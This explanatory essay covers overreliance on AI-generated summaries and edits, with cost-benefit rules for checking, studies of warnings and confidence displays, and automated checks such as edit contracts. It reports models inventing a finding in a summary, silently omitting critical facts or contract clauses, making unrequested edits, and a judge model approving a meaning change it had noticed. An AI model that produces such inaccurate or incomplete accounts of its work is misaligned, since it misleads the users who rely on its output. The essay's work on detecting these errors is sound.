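In the second part of the study, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Some of them read a summary that the researchers had edited to name the wrong sign. The researchers excluded three people who failed attention checks and compared the answers of the other 328.

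Of the people whose summary matched the video, 83.6% correctly remembered which sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those given the misleading summary. People had not simply forgotten the clip, because 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene was set by day or at night.

The design comes from earlier research on how false information affects memory. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of an accident between a car and a pedestrian, then gave some of them false information about a stop or yield sign. Across experiments with 1,242 participants, false information made later recognition less accurate, especially when it came just before the test. Sim and colleagues' participants read the summary and took the test in the same session, so the timing favoured a large effect. This timing is also realistic, since people often read a summary immediately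 before they act on it.

SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss, but if about half of the participants read each version, the difference from 50% could be chance. The difference between the two groups is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't measure only the harm. The accurate summary probably reminded some people of the right sign, so their 83.6% may be higher than they would have scored from memory alone. A third group, given a summary that didn't mention the sign, would have shown how much the accurate summary helped and how much the inaccurate one hurt.

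It is also unclear whether the summaries changed people's memories or only their answers. Some participants may have faintly remembered a stop sign but decided that the written account was more reliable. Either way, someone checking a summary accepts the error.

The two parts of the study concern different errors. The models left out the collision, while the misleading summaries changed a sign. The experiment doesn't show that people who watch a car hit a pedestrian will forget it if a summary leaves it out, and that seems unlikely for such a memorable event. People might forget a passing remark in a long meeting if the summary left it out. Researchers could test the effect of omissions by dropping the sign from some summaries, changing it in others and comparing what people remember.

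An earlier experiment found related effects with written material. According to PsyPost, people read an article and then either read an AI-generated summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. In half of the conditions, the researchers had set up the AI to mislead people by mixing false points with true ones. Deccan Herald quotes the researcher Pataranutaporn as saying that people given misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the article's real content and were less confident about what they did remember. If the same is true of unintentional errors, a bad summary could weaken a reader's grasp even of the parts it got right.

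### Expertise, labels and warnings

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. This made no detectable difference to how many accepted the wrong sign, and neither did participants' trust in AI or their familiarity with it. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing an AI wrote the text "offered zero cognitive defense".

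That conclusion is too strong, because the study might easily have missed a label that prevented the error for one reader in ten. If the groups were equal in size, about 82 people read a misleading summary with each label, and a difference of up to 15 percentage points between the groups could be chance. The result does rule out a label that protects most people, which many organisations seem to expect from the words "AI-generated".

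Another reason to expect little effect from a label here is that it doesn't identify what in the text may be wrong, and these participants could not replay the video to check. Readers who have the source can open it when they see a label, but the memory experiment can't show whether they do.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. They also found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. The consultants who received materials on prompting GPT-4 fit this pattern, since they chose the right brand no more often than those who received none. A course on checking GPT-4's answers, rather than on prompting it, might have done better.

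The doctors who reviewed messages to patients were also experts, and they missed most of the planted errors. Their expertise was not enough, though it may still have helped, since no non-experts reviewed the same messages for comparison. A commercial lawyer expects a clause on late interest to mention disputed sums, and so might notice if the payment table left them out. This is much like checking the table against a list of what should be there, and having such a list also made the model judges better.

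Such a list would cover only the usual terms. An expert should therefore be good at noticing a missing standard exception, but no better than anyone else at noticing a missing unusual one, such as a clause that lets the supplier transfer the contract to a competitor. An experiment could test this by removing a standard clause from some summaries and an unusual clause from others, then giving both kinds to lawyers and non-lawyers. If lawyers missed the unusual clause as often as non-lawyers did, their training would help least with the terms that make a particular contract different.

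## How to match trust to reliability

Checking the payment table properly against the contract takes 40 minutes, and even careful reviewers miss errors. The manufacturer can't do this for every document, so it needs a way to choose which ones to check. The choice depends on how often the model gets that kind of task wrong, how serious a mistake would be, and how many errors a check would catch.

### Trust and reliance

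*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is an action, such as sending the payment table to the accounts department without opening the contract. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A clerk may distrust the table and send it anyway because the invoice is due in ten minutes.

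People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If 95% of a model's payment tables are complete, a user who expects about 95% to be complete has calibrated trust. A user who expects 99.9% trusts the model too much, and one who expects 60% trusts it too little.

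Lee and See add two measures. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in ability. Suppose a model gets 99% of short tables right and 60% of long ones. A user who expects 90% and 85% has poor resolution, because they know long tables are riskier but badly underestimate the difference. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A user with high specificity has separate expectations for legal questions and for copied tables, and revises them when the model changes.

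Judging a model task by task matters most when its ability is uneven. A single level of trust, even if it is right on average, will be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth doing if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the document contains a serious error, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, *d* is the share of such errors that the check catches, and *c* is the cost of the check.

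Suppose 5% of the model's payment tables lack an important exception, and acting on such a table would cost the manufacturer £4,000. A full check catches 90% of these errors and takes 40 minutes, which costs £60 at £90 an hour. The check saves an average of 0.05 × £4,000 × 0.9 = £180, so it is worth doing. If the mistake would cost only £500, the check saves an average of £22.50, which is less than it costs, and the manufacturer should accept the table without it.

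We can use the rule to calculate the cost of both kinds of bad decision. Skipping the check on the £4,000 table is overreliance, which costs an average of £120 per table, and checking the £500 table is underreliance, which wastes £37.50. One bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Accepting every £500 table unchecked is cheaper than checking them, even though one in 20 will be wrong. Most experiments use a simpler definition, in which accepting any wrong answer is overreliance and rejecting any right one is underreliance.

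The share of errors that a check catches matters as much as the error rate. Doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. If the manufacturer's reviewer catches 30% of errors, checking the £4,000 table saves £60, which only covers the cost of the check.

A check may also catch one kind of error and miss another. Suppose 2% of tables have a wrong figure and 3% lack an exception. Looking up each cell in the contract might catch 90% of the wrong figures but only 10% of the missing exceptions. That check would save £72 on figures and £12 on exceptions. The total, £84, is less than half of what the full check saves.

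Checks can also vary in depth. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a cost model in which light checks catch obvious errors and deeper ones require more work, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. If there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost £1,000, a ten-minute check that costs £15 and catches half of such mistakes is worth doing, because it saves £25 on average. A full check isn't worthwhile, because it would cost £60 and save £45 on average.

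The same model includes the cost of redoing the work after a check finds an error, which the simple rule leaves out. If correcting a table costs £100, catching a £4,000 mistake saves £3,900, which makes little difference, but catching a £500 mistake saves £400, a fifth less than the simple rule gives.

A check can cost more than it saves, even when it seems prudent. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test an unreliable partner before relying on it. Not testing was the best choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 units for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. One of the six saw the test succeed and then made good decisions, so anyone judging by results would have thought the test was sensible. The scenarios were artificial and the subjects were models, but office workers can make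 the same mistake.

The rule also assumes that the user cares only about average losses. It treats a 1% chance of losing £400,000 as equal to a certain loss of £4,000. A large company may be able to think this way, but a small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £400,000 should pay more than £4,000 to avoid that risk, as it does when it buys insurance.

### Estimating the error rate

The error rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. Benchmarks can't supply it because results vary so much between fields, models and harnesses. The best source is a record of similar tasks the user has done. For each document, the record should give the length, the date, the model and product, how someone checked the output and what they found.

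Only checked documents count as evidence of a model's reliability, because people who don't check tend to overestimate the model. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) includes this effect in its simulation of AI users.

Suppose the manufacturer has fully checked 150 payment tables and found no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 150 clean tables in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. At a rate of 2%, this chance is about 5%, so the manufacturer can rule out only rates above about 2% with 95% confidence. A shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide three by the number of clean tables, which here gives 3/150, or 2%.

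At an error rate of 2%, the top of the plausible range, checking a £4,000 table saves £72, so a cautious user would keep paying £60 for the check. If all error rates seemed equally likely at the start, the average estimate after 150 clean tables is 1/152, or about 0.7%. At that rate the check saves only £24, so a user who wants the lowest average cost could reasonably stop checking. The 2% figure is safer to use when a mistake would be hard to undo.

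The next table shows how much evidence a cautious user would need before giving up the £60 check. It assumes that the check will catch 90% of errors and that the past checks used to compile the record missed none.

| Cost of a mistake | Error rate at which the check breaks even | Clean documents needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 13.3% | 21 |
| £4,000 | 1.7% | 179 |
| £100,000 | 0.07% | About 4,500 |

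A few weeks of records may be enough to justify skipping the check when a mistake would do little harm, but few users will ever collect enough error-free results to justify skipping it for a clause that limits liability.

A record of clean results is weaker evidence if the reviewers missed many errors. If the earlier reviewers caught only 30% of losses, 150 apparently clean tables are consistent with a true error rate of up to 6.6%. A record that mixes tasks is also weaker evidence about each one. If 140 of the 150 documents were one-page letters and ten were contracts, the results are consistent with an error rate of up to 26% on contracts.

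A record also loses value when the model changes, and newer versions aren't better in every respect. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5.1 preserved much more of a document than GPT 5 over 20 edits. But in the first round trip, 21.9% of GPT 5.1's runs lost at least 10 points, compared with 14.9% of GPT 5's. Someone who made only one or two changes to each document could have found the newer model less dependable.

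A record built on short documents is also a weaker guide to longer ones. In the same tests, GPT 5.4 preserved less of the longer documents, especially over many edits. Clean results on three-page contracts therefore probably understate the risk for a thirty-page one, just as clean results on single edits understate the risk of a long series. The old record still gives a reasonable first estimate when documents get longer or edits multiply, but the user needs new checks to confirm it.

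### How well people judge a model's ability

Few people keep records like this. Most form an impression of a model from a few answers and extend it to other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measures how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing how it had answered a different question. The dataset contains 18,972 of these judgments, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects including mathematics, law and literature.

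People often expected one skill to imply another, as it might in a person. For example, some became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it correctly answer a question about income and saving. Llama 2 70B answered that question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

Such expectations can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics will give it single-variable problems and get wrong answers, but would never have given those problems to the first model.

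To compare eight real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict how people's beliefs would change, and used its predictions in place of human judgments. They scored each prediction as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the person's predicted confidence that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score therefore rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. A larger *α* gives more weight to doubting wrong answers, which suits a user for whom mistakes are expensive.

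GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a user willing to delegate a question at 50% confidence (*α* = 1). The other models scored between 0.466 and 0.528. GPT-4 had the worst score for a user who requires 99% confidence (*α* = 99). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when the stakes are high, because people become overconfident in them.

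The evidence for this reversal is thin. At the 99% level, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and they were based on only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The simulated users had also seen just one answer from each model, and the models are now old. A safer reading is that GPT-4's clear advantage disappeared once mistakes had serious consequences.

Judging a single answer is also difficult. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

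A model's internal probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations increased people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers may make the same mistake with a model's summary if they take its length as a sign of reliability.

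Steyvers and colleagues also tested wording that matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. This made people's estimates more accurate, though the researchers simulated the effect by selecting from responses they had already collected. People's own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Someone who has the contract can check it when the model expresses doubt about the table.

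People can also trust a model too little. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the AI matched that record in the experiment, participants could have gained about 26 more points by accepting every answer. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

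### Warnings, confidence displays and forced checks

Software could try to correct these misjudgments. A good intervention makes people reject more of a model's wrong answers but not more of its right ones, and few interventions have done this.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the reasoning.

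On the logic questions, all three interventions helped people resist bad advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following good advice and resisting bad advice. With the other two, people also tended to follow less of the good advice, though that could be due to chance. None improved this balance for the jars. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one.

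It is encouraging that a one-sentence reminder worked, since it takes almost no effort to add, but the result comes from two questions in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that fixed disclaimers did not work, but its evidence is weak too because it relies on 52 people's ratings of their own trust.

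More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. A control group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

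| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Only word-level shading increased agreement by a statistically significant amount, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Scores for reasoning steps reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link to a source from 55.7% to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people thought the display told them enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. The scores were also unreliable, because models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

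Citations can mislead in a similar way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. Doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a source that supported it, and 34% of the time when it didn't. But doctors who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92% when it didn't. The doctors judged whether a source supported the advice, so these figures don't prove that the citations caused the difference.

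An earlier experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), points the other way. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), it linked less overreliance both to citations and to inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers. The 2025 paper suggests drawing readers' attention to such inconsistencies. This would help with a table that contradicts itself, but it may not reveal a missing exception, because the table can be consistent without it.

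Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. This reduced overreliance, but people disliked the most effective versions most. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that forced checks sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who have grown tired of alerts. If an office requires a checklist for every table, staff may therefore tick many of the boxes without really checking.

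One finding supports keeping a record of the model's errors over using any of these displays. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports, citing Rechkemmer and Yin, that a model's observed accuracy affected people's willingness to accept its answers more than its stated confidence did. If that holds for documents, a note above the payment table that reads "3 of the last 60 tables lacked an exception" might influence a reader more than "95% confident", though nobody seems to have tested this.

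### Stated confidence and missing content

The word-level and step-level displays apply only to text the model has written. Word-level shading, for instance, colours each word according to the probability the model assigned to it. In the payment table, "6%" would get almost no colour, which is appropriate because the figure is correct. But the shading can't show that an exception is missing, because the model wrote no words for it.

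If the user asked the model to score how complete the whole table was, that single score could cover omissions. None of these trials tested such a score, and it may be unreliable because model judges do badly when asked whether anything is missing. A model that has no information about its own omission also can't lower its score to account for it.

A badly calibrated score would still be useful if it ranked documents by how likely they are to contain errors. Suppose 5% of tables contain a mistake that would cost £1,000, and a check costs £60 and catches 90% of mistakes. Checking every table would save an average of £45 per table, less than the check costs. If the fifth of tables with the lowest scores contains 60% of the errors, the error rate in that group is 15%, and each check saves £135 on average. Among the rest, the error rate is 2.5% and a check saves £22.50. The user should check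 only the low-scoring fifth.

The manufacturer could test this with its own record by asking the model for a completeness score with each table, then checking whether the tables with losses scored lower. If 5% of tables have losses, 200 tables would include only about ten, enough to reveal a strong pattern but not a weak one. Without such a test, a score of 95% from the model is not a reason to skip checking a table.

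### Whether to check everything

Some experienced users recommend checking any AI output they intend to use. Illingworth co-wrote a study of poetry workshops and asked Claude to summarise it (*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, 2026). Claude reported that poetry improved memory by 27%. The study did not cover memory and contained no such figure, but only someone who knew the paper could have spotted the error from the summary alone.

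Illingworth now asks for the original source of every number and every statement worth repeating, then opens it. This takes about two minutes per source, or perhaps ten with some reading around it. When people object that this cancels out the time saved, Illingworth asks whether their reputation isn't worth it.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) argues that students who check everything equally waste time and don't develop good judgment. It recommends matching the amount of checking to how often each tool fails at each task. Students should check every reference that a model produces from memory. When a tool such as Elicit extracts data from a paper it has on file, checking a quarter of the results is usually enough.

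Much of this disagreement comes from the cost of the check. Two minutes at £90 an hour costs £3. If a published error would cost £500 and the check catches 90% of errors, it is worth doing whenever more than one figure in 150 is wrong. Illingworth's habit is easily worth it for most published work. But if making the contract's payment table by hand takes an hour, a 40-minute check uses up two-thirds of the time the model saved. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the costs of routine checking add up, so nobody knows how much of the benefit users lose this way.

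Even Illingworth's habit doesn't check everything, since it would expose the 27% but not a finding that the summary left out.

The best argument for a fixed rule is that people are poor judges of when to check. Someone who must check every table can't skip one because it looks professional or because the model did well on a legal question. But people who have to spend 40 minutes on every table will probably start to skim, and once they catch only 30% of errors, even checking a £4,000 table gains nothing.

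A workable policy is to check every document when the task is new or a mistake would be ruinous, and to switch to a random sample once the model's record is good enough. The sample is mainly for keeping that record current, because it does little to protect the documents. If 5 of 100 tables have a loss, checking 25 of the 100 will catch about one. But if an update raises the error rate to 10% and each check catches 90% of errors, 25 checks have about a 90% chance of finding at least one loss. If they find one, the manufacturer can go back to checking every table.

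## Checks that catch lost or altered content

A 40-minute check takes too long for most documents, but ordinary software can find many losses in seconds by comparing the output with the source. A few precautions also make losses less likely.

### A contract with four faults

Suppose the manufacturer asks a model to move a longer contract, with 200 numbered clauses, into a new template without changing the wording. Clauses 47, 112 and 163 are missing from the result, and the interest rate in clause 88 has changed from 6% to 8%, but nobody has noticed yet.

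A manager picks 20 clauses of the original at random and looks for each one in the new version. The chance that the sample includes none of the three missing clauses is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73

so the manager finds a missing clause only 27% of the time. The chance of finding the changed rate is 10%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing clause, the manager would have to look up 126 clauses, and for a 95% chance of finding all three, 197. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a model fails across many documents, but a poor way to find a few faults in one of them.

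The sample also has to come from the original. If the manager picks 20 clauses from the new version and checks them against the old one, the sample can't include a missing clause.

A program that compares the clause numbers in the two files finds all three missing clauses. It doesn't find the changed rate, because clause 88 is still there. A second program, which counts how often each number appears in each file, finds one "6%" too few and one "8%" too many. Together they find all four faults and take about a second to run.

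### Before the model starts

The simplest precaution is to keep an untouched copy of the source and have the model save its work under a new name. This doesn't prevent errors, but it makes later comparisons with the source possible. After several rounds of editing, it helps to compare the latest version with both the previous version and the original. If a clause disappeared in round two, it will be missing from both versions three and four, so comparing those two won't reveal the loss.

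The user should then write down what the output must keep. For the 200-clause contract, "every clause, with its number and exact wording" is enough. A list for a table or summary takes a few minutes to write. The user can include it in the request and check the result against it.

Chat products also store notes about their users, and these notes can affect what a model leaves out. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday questions whose answers needed a fact the user hadn't asked about, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone setting up a generator. Adding one saved line, "Prefers short, simple answers", made every model omit critical facts more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical fact rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Cahyono did not test work on documents, but a user with a saved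 preference for brevity may want to delete it before asking for a complete payment table.

It is safer to send a model a long document in parts. The manufacturer could send the contract in ten batches of 20 clauses and count the clauses in each batch that comes back. This limits the damage from one bad response. In tests by Laban and colleagues, models also preserved more of the content of shorter documents.

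Software or a person should split the document, at clause boundaries, because a model can lose content while splitting a text. In *ReqGenX*, models split requirements documents into single items and then used them to fill in templates. Claude kept 53% to 84% of the source content, depending on the document, and GPT-4o kept as little as 23.5%. For two of the documents, much of the loss happened during splitting. Working in batches also hides connections between parts of a contract. A model given only clauses 1 to 20 can't correct a schedule at the back, so a change that affects several places requires a search of the whole contract afterwards.

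Finally, the model should generate as little of the document as the job allows. It should add a single sentence with a targeted replacement, and make a mechanical change throughout a file with a short program. GPT-5.5 completed far more office tasks when it could run programs. Targeted replacements can still go wrong. In Liu's tests, search-and-replace edits reproduced the correct document in 81% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. The errors arose because the text to be replaced sometimes occurred more than once. Including the clause number or heading in the search text avoids most of this ambiguity.

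### Telling the model to keep everything

Many users add a line such as "do not omit anything" to their prompts. This is easy and usually helps, but it is a poor substitute for checking the output.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from computer code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Because the researchers had created the bugs, they knew the smallest possible fix. In one case, that fix changed a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60.

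The researchers then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Unnecessary changes fell in all 50 model configurations, from an average of about 20% of the function's length to 13%. The share of successful fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, unnecessary changes fell from 30% to 16%, which is still a lot for functions that average ten lines.

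*Voice Under Revision* (2026) tentatively suggests that asking a model to preserve the writer's voice restrains what the model adds more than it protects what the model tends to remove. In personal narratives, the request reduced the shift in the use of emotion words by about 55%, but the shift in first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

Cahyono tested two remedies for omission. The models had a saved note describing the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked them to keep it simple. The first remedy was an instruction never to leave out anything that could affect the user's decision, safety, money or legal position, and to say so if it left out any details. In the second, the model first listed one to three must-know points without seeing the note, then wrote a simple answer that had to include them.

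The table gives the share of answers that lacked at least one critical fact.

| Model | No pressure to be brief | Pressure to be brief | With the instruction | With points listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

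The instruction was much better at producing disclaimers than at restoring facts. The share of Gemini's answers with an unacknowledged omission fell from 54% to 5%, but 58% of its answers still lacked something critical. The disclaimers may not help readers much, because even a general remark that the answer leaves out some details counted as an acknowledgment, and such a remark doesn't tell readers what to look up. Listing the points first restored more content than the instruction did in four of the five models, and about as much in Claude Haiku 5.5.

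Models wrote and graded these questions, and no expert checked them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern matches research on scientific summaries, where a general warning against inaccuracy backfired and an instruction to preserve each claim's certainty helped. So "keep every exception to the interest rule" probably works better than "do not omit anything".

### Comparing the output with the source

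The easiest check on a model's output is to count its parts and compare the totals with the original document's. A program can count clauses, table rows, headings, footnotes and pictures in seconds. Comparing labels, such as clause or invoice numbers, is better than comparing totals, because the total stays the same if a model drops one entry and invents another. Labels are less useful if the model drops three of 200 clauses and renumbers the rest from 1 to 197. In that case, comparing totals shows that three are missing, and comparing headings shows which. Counting can't detect lost or altered text within a clause.

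To find changed names, dates and numbers, a program extracts them from both texts and reports any that appear more or less often in the new text than in the original. It has to count repeats, because a program that lists only the distinct values will miss the change between 6% and 8% in clause 88 if both figures appear elsewhere in the contract. Even a full count misses two figures that have swapped places, unless the program compares the texts clause by clause. The check also raises false alarms when "60 days" becomes "sixty days".

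This check can find losses that general measures of similarity miss. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 91,953 rewritten abstracts with the originals. The rewrites stayed close to the originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but some numbers and capitalised terms had disappeared. How often this happened varied among the 23 model versions. The study doesn't estimate how many of these losses mattered.

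A program can also check for small words. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a tool that compares what an assistant has saved to memory with the original conversation, looking for changes such as a dropped "if", a lost hedge or date, or a denial that has become an assertion. If it can't match a saved sentence to anything in the conversation, it reports the sentence as "uncheckable" instead of passing it. Any checking program should do this, because otherwise users can't tell a clause it failed to read from one that has no faults.

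When most of a document should stay the same, the strongest check is a program that sets aside the clauses the model was allowed to change and requires the rest to match the original character for character. If the model was asked to change only the notice period in a 200-clause contract, the other 199 clauses should be identical, and the program will find even a "shall" that has become "may". A person still has to read the notice clause, because the program doesn't check it.

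A plain text comparison ignores formatting and formulas, so for office files the program has to inspect the file's structure. Jiang and colleagues wrote such checks to test office agents. Some confirmed that a formula was still a formula, and others that an untouched worksheet had survived. They then planted 180 faults in copies of 36 correct files, and the checks caught 174. The manufacturer can test its own program on a smaller scale by deleting a clause and changing a figure in a copy, then confirming that the program reports both.

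#### Reading the differences

A marked-up comparison, such as the one Word's Compare command produces, shows every insertion and deletion. Reading it after a small edit takes a few minutes and catches unrequested changes anywhere in the text. After a full rewrite, nearly every sentence is marked, and a reader can easily miss a change to one important word.

Model judges also do worse with heavily reworded text. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one misleading change in each of 80 passages, such as turning "often" into "always", and asked four models whether the passage had kept its meaning. One of the four, Gemma 4 31B, also reworded everything in each passage except the altered sentence. The judges saw these reworded versions twice, the second time with a checklist covering each claim's certainty, frequency, scope and qualifications.

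The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

| Judge | Only the one change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek detected a change in a reworded passage but approved the passage anyway, describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". This may explain why a checklist that made such changes grounds for rejection helped so much. Kaliutau did not test the checklist on good rewrites, so nobody knows how many of those it would reject. Many of the reworded passages may also have had other changes in meaning, though these should have given the judges more reason to reject them.

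These results support editing for substance first and for style in a separate step. The manufacturer can then read a short list of substantive differences before the style edits add others throughout the document.

#### Round trips and item-by-item checks

A round trip is a useful check for conversions. A new session that has never seen the original converts the output back, and a program compares the result with the source. The second conversion can introduce errors too, so a difference is only a reason to look more closely. The check can also miss a loss if the model fills the gap with standard wording when converting back. Both problems are smaller if an ordinary program does the return conversion.

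If the form and the wording have both changed, as in the payment table, someone has to go through the source and look for each item in the output. Of the checks in this section, only this one can find almost any omission or alteration in almost any kind of output. It is also the slowest, and it depends on the checker staying attentive through 200 statements.

### RevGuard: limits on each edit

All these comparisons depend on someone remembering to run them. *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's edit before saving it. In its example, an agent is changing a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. If the agent then saves the whole file using the version it first read, the co-author's work disappears without any error message.

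RevGuard gives each edit a set of limits, called an edit contract, and works in five steps:

1. The system records which version of the files the agent has read.
2. A model turns the user's request into an edit contract. This lists the files the agent may change, the maximum number of lines it may change, and exact fragments of text that must survive. Another model can review the draft, and ordinary software puts it into final form.
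3. The agent prepares its change without touching the saved files. It can no longer loosen the contract.
4. Software previews the change. It blocks the edit if the agent has changed a file outside the list, exceeded the line limit or damaged a protected fragment.
5. The system saves, or "commits", exactly the version it previewed. If anyone has changed the files in the meantime, it refuses, and the agent must start again from the new version or give up.

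One test task was to change a title from "A Baseline Paper" to "A Transaction-Safe Paper". The edit contract allowed changes to one file and no more than two lines, and protected three fragments, including the author's name. An edit contract for setting a new notice period in the supply contract could similarly allow a few changed lines and protect the clauses on interest and liability.

#### The trials

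In the main trial, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 edited documents written in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific papers. The researchers ran 144 runs across 12 tasks and planted faults, such as deleting text that the edit was supposed to preserve. None of these faults reached the saved files, and the agents completed the requested edit in 136 runs (94%). Each run cost about eight US cents.

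Having a second model review the edit contract brought 7 of 48 contracts closer to what the request needed, without weakening their protection. But the agent completed 46 of 48 edits with or without the review. With contracts written by the researchers, it completed 44. A contract can be so strict that the agent abandons a legitimate edit.

A larger stress test compared RevGuard with simpler methods on 30 tasks, using three editing models. The researchers later added Git to the comparison. Git is a widely used program that tracks versions of files and merges changes made by different people.

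| Method | Successful runs | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Replacing a passage, with no edit contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| RevGuard, contract drafted by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| RevGuard, contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Whole-file replacement also saved no planted faults, but it succeeded in less than 5% of its runs. Git succeeded in all 36 runs where the only difficulty was that the files had changed during the edit. In the other 144 runs, it succeeded 17 times and saved 123 faults. Every merge it attempted finished without a conflict, because Git checks whether two sets of changes collide and has no information about which changes the user asked for.

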